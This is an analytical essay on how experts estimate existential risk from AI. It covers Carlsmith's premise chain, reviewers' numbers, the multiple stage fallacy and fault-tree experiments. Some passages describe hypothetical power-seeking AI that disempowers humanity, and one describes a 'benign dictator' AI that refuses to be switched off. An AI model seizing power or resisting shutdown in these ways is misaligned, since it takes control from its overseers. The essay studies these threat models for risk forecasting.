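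| Adversarial collaboration | AI causes extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population under 1 million or world output under $1 trillion a year for a million years | 2100 (start of the collapse) |
| Survey of 24 AI risks | A risk causes, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 |

Suppose one person gives a 12% chance to an AI takeover that leaves millions of people alive and the economy growing, 3% to a permanent collapse, and 5% to extinction. Suppose also that all three would come from power-seeking AI before 2070. This person would answer 20% to Carlsmith's question, 8% to the adversarial collaboration's, and 5% to the one in the conditional trees. If three different people gave these answers, they would seem to disagree by a factor of four. The mean of their answers, 11%, isn't the probability of any of the three outcomes.

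An analyst can still use the answer to one question to set a limit on the answer to another. Extinction by 2100 can't be more likely than extinction or collapse by 2100, so a coherent person's answer to the narrower question is a minimum for the broader one. An analyst can't do this with Carlsmith's question and the others, because his has an earlier deadline and excludes catastrophes caused by people misusing an obedient AI.

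The adversarial collaboration gives a rough measure of how much the definition of catastrophe matters. On existential catastrophe, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked instead about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the ratio was 32. Much of the sceptics' very low figure therefore reflected how hard they think it is to destroy humanity completely. But the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 31, so the groups disagreed about more than the definition.

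### Forgetting what to assume

In Carlsmith's argument, experts should estimate the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier premises are true. The reviewers' form included this condition in every question, but other versions of the argument omit it. Thorstad, for example, restates the premises as unconditional claims in his paper on power-seeking theorems and notes the change in a footnote. That is fine for discussing the argument, but a reader who estimated the probabilities of those claims and multiplied them would get the wrong answer.

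Carlsmith's own numbers show how large the mistake can be. His overall chance that the first five premises are all true is 5.4%, and his chance that all six are true is 5.1%. If he had entered 5.1% for the last premise instead of 95%, his total would have been:

0.054 × 0.051 = 0.0028, or about 0.3%

His beliefs would be the same, but the total would be about 18 times lower. If he had made this mistake at every premise, entering the chance that that premise and all earlier ones are true, the total would have been 0.003%.

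The anonymous computer scientist may have made a mistake of this kind. This reviewer's answer to the last premise was far below 0.1%, which Carlsmith marks as a possible misinterpretation in his table of the reviews. Taken literally, the answer means that if AI permanently took power from nearly everyone, it would almost certainly not be a catastrophe. The answer makes more sense as the chance that the whole sequence happens. Correcting it would still leave the reviewer's overall estimate low, because the answer on disempowerment was also far below 1%. Even with 95% on the last premise and certainty on the one left blank, the product would be under 0.4%.

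Some superforecasters may have done the same, which would help explain why two AI experts gave totals far above the products of their answers. One answered 7%, 5% and 6% on the last three premises and gave a total of 5%. These answers make sense as overall chances of a failure, of disempowerment and of catastrophe. The other answered 40%, 15% and 10% and gave a total of 15%. Neither set fits this reading perfectly, since the first expert's 6% for a catastrophe that follows disempowerment shouldn't exceed the 5% for disempowerment, and the second expert's total should be 10%. But this still seems a better explanation than both experts believing that permanent disempowerment would probably not be a catastrophe.

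An expert can also accept the earlier premises but fail to think through what they imply. Suppose there is an 80% chance that governments are careful about AI and a 20% chance that they are careless. Careful governments have a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure, and a 5% chance that such a failure leads to disempowerment. For careless governments, the figures are 80% and 60%. Once the failure has happened, the chance that governments are careless is:

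(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

The chance of disempowerment is then 0.67 × 0.60 + 0.33 × 0.05, or about 42%. An expert who assumes the failure but keeps today's 80% chance that governments are careful would answer 16%.

Good Judgment's version of the survey warned superforecasters that people might fail to condition on the earlier premises or to account for correlations between premises. It also asked whether the product of their estimates differed from the total they would have given directly. This is a useful check, but it came in the final section, and a mismatch doesn't show which premise they misjudged.

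### Whether losing power is a catastrophe

Carlsmith's last premise is that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gave it 95%, while the superforecasters' final median was 40%. Some of that gap may be about ethics, since the estimate depends on which futures the forecaster considers valuable.

Suppose two people agree that if AI takes over, there is a 30% chance that it builds a thriving civilization of conscious machines and a 70% chance that it builds nothing worth having. Both are asked how likely it is that a takeover would be catastrophic. One values the machines' lives as much as human lives and answers 70%. The other thinks any future that humans don't control is a disaster and answers 100%. Forecasting records and new evidence about AI wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they already expect the same things to happen.

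Garfinkel gave this premise 75% and offered several reasons for doubt. If humans stayed in charge, they might treat conscious AI systems terribly, in which case losing power by accident could be morally better. He also imagined AI as a benign dictator that cares about people's welfare but won't let anyone switch it off. If human values are likely to get worse over time, the present generation might prefer that.

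Carlsmith wasn't sure that the benign dictator would count as disempowerment, and was inclined to say it wouldn't if people could still direct a great many resources as they wished. A reviewer could reasonably make this judgment at either the fifth premise or the sixth. Suppose two reviewers agree that 40% of trillion-dollar failures end with AI in charge, and that a quarter of those outcomes are benign. One counts the benign cases as disempowerment and answers 40% for the fifth premise and 75% for the sixth. The other doesn't, and answers 30% and 100%. Both products are 30%, but anyone comparing the answers premise by premise would wrongly conclude that the reviewers disagree about both premises.

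The superforecasters' 40% may reflect misunderstandings of the question as well as their values. In the first round, five of the 21 gave 10% or less on the last premise, and at least some of them had probably forgotten to assume disempowerment. One of the five gave two alternatives, under 0.5% or 5%, which also suggests uncertainty about the question. Some of these mistakes may have survived into the final round.

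The values question also affects the total much less than the superforecasters' low answer on disempowerment does. Replacing 40% with 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### Finding out what an expert meant

Pile sorting, MTAIR's card exercise, could reveal where experts differ over the meaning of terms that nobody had thought to define. It is probably most useful before a model is built. But no results from outside experts have been published, so there is little evidence that it works for AI risk. It also doesn't show how much a difference in meaning changes an expert's probability estimates.

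Test cases take less effort and are more specific. Before giving a probability of disempowerment, each expert could say whether it includes the world of *The Age of Em*, the benign dictator, and a world where AI systems peacefully outgrow human institutions. If the experts sort the cases differently, the modelers know that the definition needs work. The modelers should also ask how likely each case is, since a dispute over a case with a 0.1% chance hardly matters. Test cases can't help when whoever wrote the question hasn't decided what it means, but they make this obvious.

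Another remedy is to ask experts to restate the question. The reviewers' form asked for a summary of the whole argument, and Garfinkel used his own words so that any misunderstanding would be easier to see. His summary revealed a difference that he and Carlsmith later argued about at length. Carlsmith replied that the summary was basically right, but that describing planning as simulation was more specific than he intended. But someone who summarizes the argument well can still forget a condition five questions later. It would be safer to have experts state, at each premise, what they are assuming has already happened.

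Written reasons also help because they can reveal doubtful entries that nobody could spot from the number alone. Good Judgment's original data listed 0.01% for several answers from one superforecaster. When Carlsmith read that superforecaster's review, he thought the text supported different entries, including "No answer" and "Less than .5%".

The adversarial collaboration relied mainly on strict resolution criteria, which make it much clearer what would count but can miss what worries people. The Forecasting Research Institute had wanted a definition of existential catastrophe closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which Carlsmith also draws on in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* That definition would have included permanent dystopias and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The researchers couldn't find satisfactory criteria for these, and their advisers from the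 concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

The study's definition of catastrophe excludes some outcomes that people consider existential catastrophes. A commenter named Ryan wrote that it covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. In one of his scenarios, AI systems kill billions of people as they seize power, then leave the survivors a tiny share of the universe's resources. Because the universe is so large, that share could support an enormous population and a rapidly growing economy, so the outcome would not meet the study's definition. If Ryan put the risk of takeover catastrophe at 40%, he would answer 10% under that definition, the same as someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects every takeover to end in extinction.

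The study also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. Ryan asked whether displacement includes cases where people choose to follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well, or gradually turn themselves into AI. The researchers agreed that the question allows for good outcomes and is unclear about humans merging with AI. The groups' median answers, 2045 and 2450, may therefore differ partly because the groups understood displacement differently.

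Ryan suggested asking instead when civilization would use more than a hundredth of the Sun's energy output. That would be much easier to judge, but the researchers pointed out that it doesn't show whether AI has taken over. He also proposed asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This is closer to the worry, but it needs a further condition to exclude AI systems that people deliberately chose as successors and would still be happy with. Judging that condition requires some of the same value judgments the strict wording was supposed to avoid.

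A study could ask experts about both a strictly defined outcome and a more loosely defined one. If an expert answers 10% to the strict question and 40% to the looser one, as Ryan would in the example above, the difference shows how much of their concern the strict definition leaves out. The looser answers would be harder to compare between experts, but the modelers would no longer mistake a worried expert for a fairly relaxed one.

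## Disagreement about numbers and disagreement about structure

When two experts accept the same premises and read them the same way, simple arithmetic shows which premises account for their disagreement. Kokotajlo's probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to a risk of 43.5%, about 84 times Aschenbrenner's 0.52%. The arithmetic is less useful for reviewers who objected to the premises themselves, as Soares, Lifland and several others did.

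### Splitting a gap by premise

Each total is a product, so the ratio between two totals is the product of the ratios at each premise. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which gives each premise a share of the gap:

share = log(k / a) / log(K / A)

Here k and a are Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's answers to one premise, and K and A are the products of their six answers.

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner | Ratio | Share of the gap |
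|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 25% | 3.1 | 25% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 40% | 1.9 | 14% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 65% | 1.4 | 7% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 20% | 4.8 | 35% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 15% |

The ratio is a better measure than the difference in percentage points because it is the same regardless of whose answers we start from. If Aschenbrenner adopted Kokotajlo's 95% on disempowerment, his total would rise by two points, from 0.5% to 2.5%. If Kokotajlo adopted Aschenbrenner's 20%, his total would fall by 34 points, from 44% to 9%.

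Kokotajlo's answers imply a risk about two million times as high as Thorstad's. Alignment difficulty accounts for 46% of that gap and disempowerment for 36%, while timelines account for almost none of it. Discussing when APS systems will arrive could help bring Kokotajlo closer to Aschenbrenner, but it would barely narrow his gap with Thorstad.

These shares are sensitive to very small answers. Open Philanthropy asked only for rough probabilities, and Thorstad might as easily have written 1% for alignment difficulty as 0.1%. Alignment difficulty's share would then drop from 46% to 35%, and disempowerment would become the largest item. The shares can't be calculated if any answer is zero. They also mean little for two people whose totals nearly agree, such as Wallace and the anonymous engineer. Wallace's answer on timelines is a ninth of the engineer's, and his answer on high-impact failures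 is about nine times as high, so the two differences almost cancel. Listing the ratios of their answers is better for such a pair.

A more serious problem is that one belief can affect several answers. The five reviewers who gave the highest answers on alignment difficulty all gave at least 64% on disempowerment. Of the other six who answered both, only Wallace went above 50%. The premises don't require this pattern, since alignment could be very hard in a world that is good at containing failures. Each reviewer's general picture of how AI will go probably influenced both answers. Aschenbrenner also said that expecting APS systems to arrive late made him more hopeful about aligning them, so settling the timelines question could close more than 25% of his gap with Kokotajlo.

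Some of the disagreement lies outside the premises. The totals that Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner stated, 65% and 0.5%, differ by a factor of 130, while the products of their six answers differ by a factor of 84. Nearly all of the increase comes from Kokotajlo, who didn't trust the product of his answers.

### Objections to the premises

Soares preferred Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument, which merges the last three premises into one and drops incentives. With six premises, disempowerment and alignment difficulty account for similar shares of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith (33% and 31%). With three, the merged premise, which covers everything after alignment, accounts for 55%. Neither version is wrong, but which premise they disagree about most depends partly on how Carlsmith divided the argument.

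Soares also answered about a different set of AI systems. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he replaces APS systems with AI that can think long and deeply enough to do things like design dangerous nanotechnology. He acknowledges that this might explain some of the apparent disagreement. If the systems he considers are more dangerous on average than APS systems, his 95% for the last step of the short version isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 20%.

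Several of Soares's numbers reflect a belief that is not among the six premises. He thinks that what a mind can achieve jumps sharply as the quality of its thinking improves. He expected that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers would let him do a lot that a million hours by six-year-olds would not. If AI is like that, it might go from harmless to unstoppable with little in between, which would leave less time to fix alignment and make a survivable trillion-dollar failure unlikely.

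Carlsmith found the example fairly convincing but doubted the general rule, because the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved gradually. He asked how Soares's numbers would change if AI advanced more slowly or if world-dominating technology were harder to build, since he suspected these assumptions were an important source of disagreement. The six premises have no place to record the answer. With a model that has a node for sudden jumps, such as MTAIR's, both men could have estimated the chance of a jump directly and then estimated the later steps with and without one.

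Soares's main structural objection was that Carlsmith had listed what must go wrong for humanity to lose control, when the better list is of what must go right for it to survive. He gave an illustration with numbers that he said were not his own:

- Humanity has at least 20 years to prepare (50%).
- The technical problem of alignment turns out to be fairly easy (75%).
- Researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it (60%).

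If survival requires all three, its probability is 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%, so the risk is 77.5%. Each estimate seems as moderate as those Carlsmith used to reach 5%.

Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. For example, a competent field might succeed in 15 years, and a mediocre one might solve an easy problem. Suppose the three conditions together guarantee survival, but humanity still has a 30% chance if any of them fails. The probability of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 = 46%, about double the 22.5% that results if all three are required. This is a good reply, but it also applies to Carlsmith's own list if catastrophe can happen when one of his premises is false.

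Lifland made the related complaint that the premises encourage people to picture some AI system and judge whether it would take over. Lifland wanted them to start instead from a lasting safe situation, where nobody releases dangerous AI any more, and judge how likely the world is to reach it. The two approaches differ most when many developers can build dangerous systems. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one developer does is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. A forecaster who pictures a single cautious company could easily answer 5%. Carlsmith agreed that a lasting safe situation is necessary and that his report could have emphasized it more. But he thought that forecasting good futures in general would bring in too many other dangers, including the deliberate misuse of AI that works as intended.

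Other reviewers wanted smaller changes to the model, according to the summary in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Nanda wanted a separate variable for warning shots, meaning failures serious enough to alarm people but not to end human control. Levinstein wanted more attention to people handing power to AI voluntarily. The anonymous computer scientist objected that the premises leave out the connection between catastrophes caused by misuse and those caused by misalignment. Reviewers could enter these objections as comments on Open Philanthropy's form, but the six numbers don't reflect them.

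### Adding a second route

Adding a new route to catastrophe to a model can change two experts' total probabilities by very different amounts, even if neither expert changes their original answers. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires misaligned AI to do a trillion dollars of damage. Participants in the Analytica workshop pointed out that AI might instead gain power legally and do little visible damage first. This second route begins where the fourth premise fails, so the two routes can't both happen and their probabilities can be added.

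Suppose that if the first three premises hold and no such failure occurs, there is a 20% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity in this quieter way. The 20% is only for illustration. With Carlsmith's 2021 values, the calculation is:

- Original route: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%
- Second route: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 1.4%
- Total: 6.5%

The anonymous engineer gave only 10% to the fourth premise, so there is a 90% chance of being on the branch where the second route begins:

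- Original route: 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 2.3%
- Second route: 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 4.5%
- Total: 6.8%

Carlsmith's total rises by about a quarter, and the engineer's triples. The engineer had seemed less than half as worried as Carlsmith, but now seems slightly more worried. In practice, the engineer might give the new route much less than 20%, since someone who trusts people to prevent accidents may also trust them to notice a gradual loss of control, but we can't tell from the original form.

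Leaving out the second route can also make a safety measure look far more valuable than it is. In Carlsmith's one-route model, a law that halved the chance of a trillion-dollar failure, from 65% to 32.5%, would also halve the risk, from 5.1% to 2.6%. With both routes, the risk would fall only from 6.5% to 5.2%, because people would still lose control quietly in some of the worlds that avoid a dramatic failure.

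Reviewers and critics disagree about how much risk lies outside Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith thought that nearly any story of an AI takeover would include a trillion dollars of damage, strong incentives and hard alignment problems. Soares expected more risk from outside the premises, mainly from developers accidentally releasing a system that didn't even look safe, and from surprising violations of some clause in the premises. Neither put a figure on each omitted route, so their disagreement about the list of routes is still expressed mostly in words rather than numbers.

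### The multi-stage fallacy

Critics also say that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky named this the multiple stage fallacy. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates it with a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

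Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages with the beliefs he held at the start. To judge them properly, Silver would have had to imagine watching Trump win for months and ask what he would believe about Trump by then.

Over a long chain, this error compounds. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to a gloomy view of AI, on which each of six steps has a 90% probability, and a 70% chance to a hopeful view, on which each has 40%. The first step then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%. If this person answers 55% every time, the total is 2.8%. But each step that comes true is evidence for the gloomy view, so the answers should climb, reaching 88% at the sixth step. The correct total is:

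0.3 × 0.9⁶ + 0.7 × 0.4⁶ = 16%

The person has made no mistake about either view, yet the total comes out nearly six times too low.

The other two errors on Yudkowsky's list are ignoring alternative routes, as in the previous example, and giving middling answers to everything, which people who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to do. *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination in late March 2016. That corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Without the market price, a forecaster who gave 90% for the convention might have sounded reckless.

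Soares applied the same point to Carlsmith. If people feel safest giving probabilities near 50%, multiplying them over n steps gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* guessed that the fallacy was the main methodological crux between them.

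Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. An appendix to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* includes the three-premise version, but he made its numbers consistent with the longer one, so it can't show whether using six steps had lowered his estimate. The appendix also rewords each claim as a prediction that things will be fine, which gives about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Carlsmith meant this to help people who feel that a careful thinker should give low probabilities to any claim. But as Soares pointed out, the rewording doesn't help with the fallacy, because humanity now survives if any one of the claims is true. Someone who answers 50% to all six gets a 63 in 64 chance of survival, the same 1.6% risk as before.

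Carlsmith's best reply was that leaving a claim whole can also mislead people. "You will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you" requires several unlikely things, and someone who judges it as one event may forget some of them. He thought that an argument really does have a certain number of separate parts, and that a modeler needs judgment to find them. If one underlying factor drives several steps, such as how sharply AI capabilities jump, that factor should be its own premise. This seems right, but it also counts against his six premises, which leave such factors out. Carlsmith said he hoped to work on versions that included them.

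When Good Judgment asked superforecasters about this bias, it also asked whether their direct estimates were higher or lower than the products of their answers (Carlsmith prints the question in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*). Their first-round numbers partly answer this. Of the 17 who gave one complete set of figures, 12 stated a total that matches the product, four stated a higher one, and one stated a lower one (12% against a product of 16%).

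Most of them therefore didn't correct for the fallacy, even after a question told them which way the bias supposedly ran. They may have considered it and found no bias, or they may have just multiplied the probabilities. A much better test would have randomly assigned people to receive either three premises or six, but none of the exercises on Carlsmith's argument did this.

A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has committed the fallacy. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog gave five ways that humanity might escape a catastrophe from misaligned AI:

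1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
2. Ordinary training makes them safe (70%).
3. Better alignment methods work where ordinary training fails (70%).
4. People catch a misaligned AI after a near miss and shut it down (60%).
5. A misaligned AI proves unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%. The blogger knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, because each number was conditional on the earlier escapes failing.

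Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that stating the condition isn't enough. Harms objected especially to the blogger's appeal to general uncertainty about each step, and showed that the same habit can make the risk look enormous. If someone splits the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, the risk over the century is 63%. The 99% seems cautious for any single year, but that person hasn't considered what a world that had already survived 60 years would be like.

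Harms also listed routes that the five stages miss. One powerful AI might go rogue while most are aligned, or people might lose control gradually as they compete to keep up. The blogger considered misuse separately and gave it 8%, about three times the 2.6% for misalignment. Harms also disliked counting a possible global ban as a reason for optimism when the debate is about whether to have one. The fourth stage, the chance of a shutdown, has a similar problem. Without it, the other four answers give 6.5%, which is more useful than 2.6% to a government deciding whether to prepare for a shutdown.

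It is still unclear whether estimates from long chains of conditional probabilities are usually too low. Critics cite Trump's nomination, but they chose it after the result was known, and events that a good forecaster gives a 2% chance should happen occasionally. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the fallacy can only come from the probabilities people give or the routes they omit. Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's direct estimates were higher than their chained ones, which suggests that the effect is real for some people. But Soares's estimate was only slightly lower with six steps than with three, which suggests that the effect can't explain most of the gap between the reviewers.

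### Experiments on how layout changes estimates

Psychologists have tested how a model's layout affects the numbers people put into it, though not with models of AI catastrophe. The best-known study is *Fault Trees* by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978). They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how many failures belonged on each branch. The branches included the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and the last was for "all other problems".

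People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram without three branches that the first group thought covered about 39% of failures. The second group should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but their average was only 14%. Experienced mechanics also paid too little attention to what was missing. People gave a cause more weight when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one.

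Later experiments mostly confirmed the effect but complicated the explanation. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo (1988) found it among people in the hospitality industry and attributed it to causes being harder to think of when the diagram doesn't show them. In *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, Edward Hirt and John Castellan (1988) argued that people also assign some missing causes to similar branches that remain. A person who sees no battery branch, for instance, might count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. The modeler would then get the wrong number for both branches, even though the person hadn't forgotten the battery.

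Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) found a similar pattern without a diagram. Naming the parts of an event made the whole seem more likely. In *Support Theory*, students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. When others estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%.

These experiments support the complaint about missing routes. If a model describes one route to catastrophe in detail, experts will probably give too little weight to the others, even if the form has a box for "anything else". But the same effect could exaggerate the risk in a fault tree with dozens of named routes joined by OR gates, because experts may give each one a little probability. Someone could make AI look safer or more dangerous by choosing which routes to spell out.

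Some evidence supports Carlsmith on events that must all happen. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles. Most preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles to a bet on a single draw with a 50% chance, even though the seven draws succeed only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). People also undervalued a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red, which succeeds 52% of the time. So a direct estimate might well be too high for a catastrophe that needs six steps, and might be too low for one with many possible routes.

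Breaking a question into parts can also improve accuracy. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) found that students estimated unfamiliar quantities better this way. But those questions had checkable answers, and students could estimate the parts without imagining a changed world. The later premises in Carlsmith's chain do require imagining one, so the finding only weakly supports breaking estimates of AI risk into parts.

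### Keeping more than one structure

If experts disagree about the structure, a modeler can combine several models into one estimate. Barrett and Baum suggested this for the gates in their fault tree that they couldn't label AND or OR. Each version gets a weight, and the combined probability is:

P = w × P₁ + (1 − w) × P₂

With four safety measures, equal weights on the AND version's 6% and the OR version's 94% give a 50% chance of unsafe goals. Someone who has no idea which version is right could reasonably bet on 50%, but that number doesn't show the most useful fact, that the result depends almost entirely on whether one working measure is enough. Two people with opposite views on that question could also both accept 50% as a compromise without learning anything about each other's reasoning.

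The weights have to change as evidence comes in. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one gives an 80% chance of a serious AI incident this decade while the other gives 20%. If the incident happens, the first model's weight should rise from 50% to 80%. A team that collects weights once and never updates them will gradually get the wrong answer. Experts also can't sensibly weight a model nobody has thought of, so the weights usually add up to 100% over a list that is probably incomplete.

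Another way is to build one model with switches that let users change its structural assumptions, as MTAIR proposed. A switch could turn on the second route to disempowerment, or the dates that Bates added to Carlsmith's steps. Experts answer the shared questions once, and anyone can see how much each structural choice changes the result. In the example above, turning on the second route raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.5% and the engineer's from 2.3% to 6.8%. A weighted average would not show that this choice affects the engineer's total more than Carlsmith's.

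Each yes-or-no switch doubles the number of versions of the model, so five switches make 32. Experts may also have to answer under assumptions they reject. Thorstad could be asked for the chance of disempowerment if most goals do lead AI to seek power, but to answer carefully he would have to imagine that his main objection was wrong. Many users will also keep the default settings, so the builder's choice of defaults can have as much influence as a weight would. Some disagreements can't be represented by a switch, because the two sides would describe the choice differently. Soares's alternative to Carlsmith's chain, for example, was a different list, with survival as the outcome to explain.

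The remaining option is to give each side its own model and report the results separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports its two groups' totals separately, with 20% for the concerned participants and 0.12% for the sceptics. The average, about 10%, would have described neither group. Separate reports represent people's beliefs most faithfully and are the best option for an expert like Goertzel who doesn't accept the shared diagram.

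But reporting each side separately can exaggerate a division. The institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the lack of anyone in the middle is weak evidence about experts in general. A median for each side also hides disagreements within it, and two separately drawn models may have no nodes in common, which makes it impossible to work out how much each premise contributes to the gap between their estimates. A minister deciding whether to approve a law then has two numbers and no way to choose between them.

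It would be sensible to let experts draw or correct their own models first, then turn the differences into switches where both sides accept the wording, and apply weights only when a decision requires a single number. Whoever chooses the weights should publish each model's unweighted result beside the average.

A project that has the resources for only one model could still ask experts how much of the risk lies outside it. Carlsmith and Lifland volunteered an estimate, but the reviewers' form didn't include this question, so most of the others gave none.
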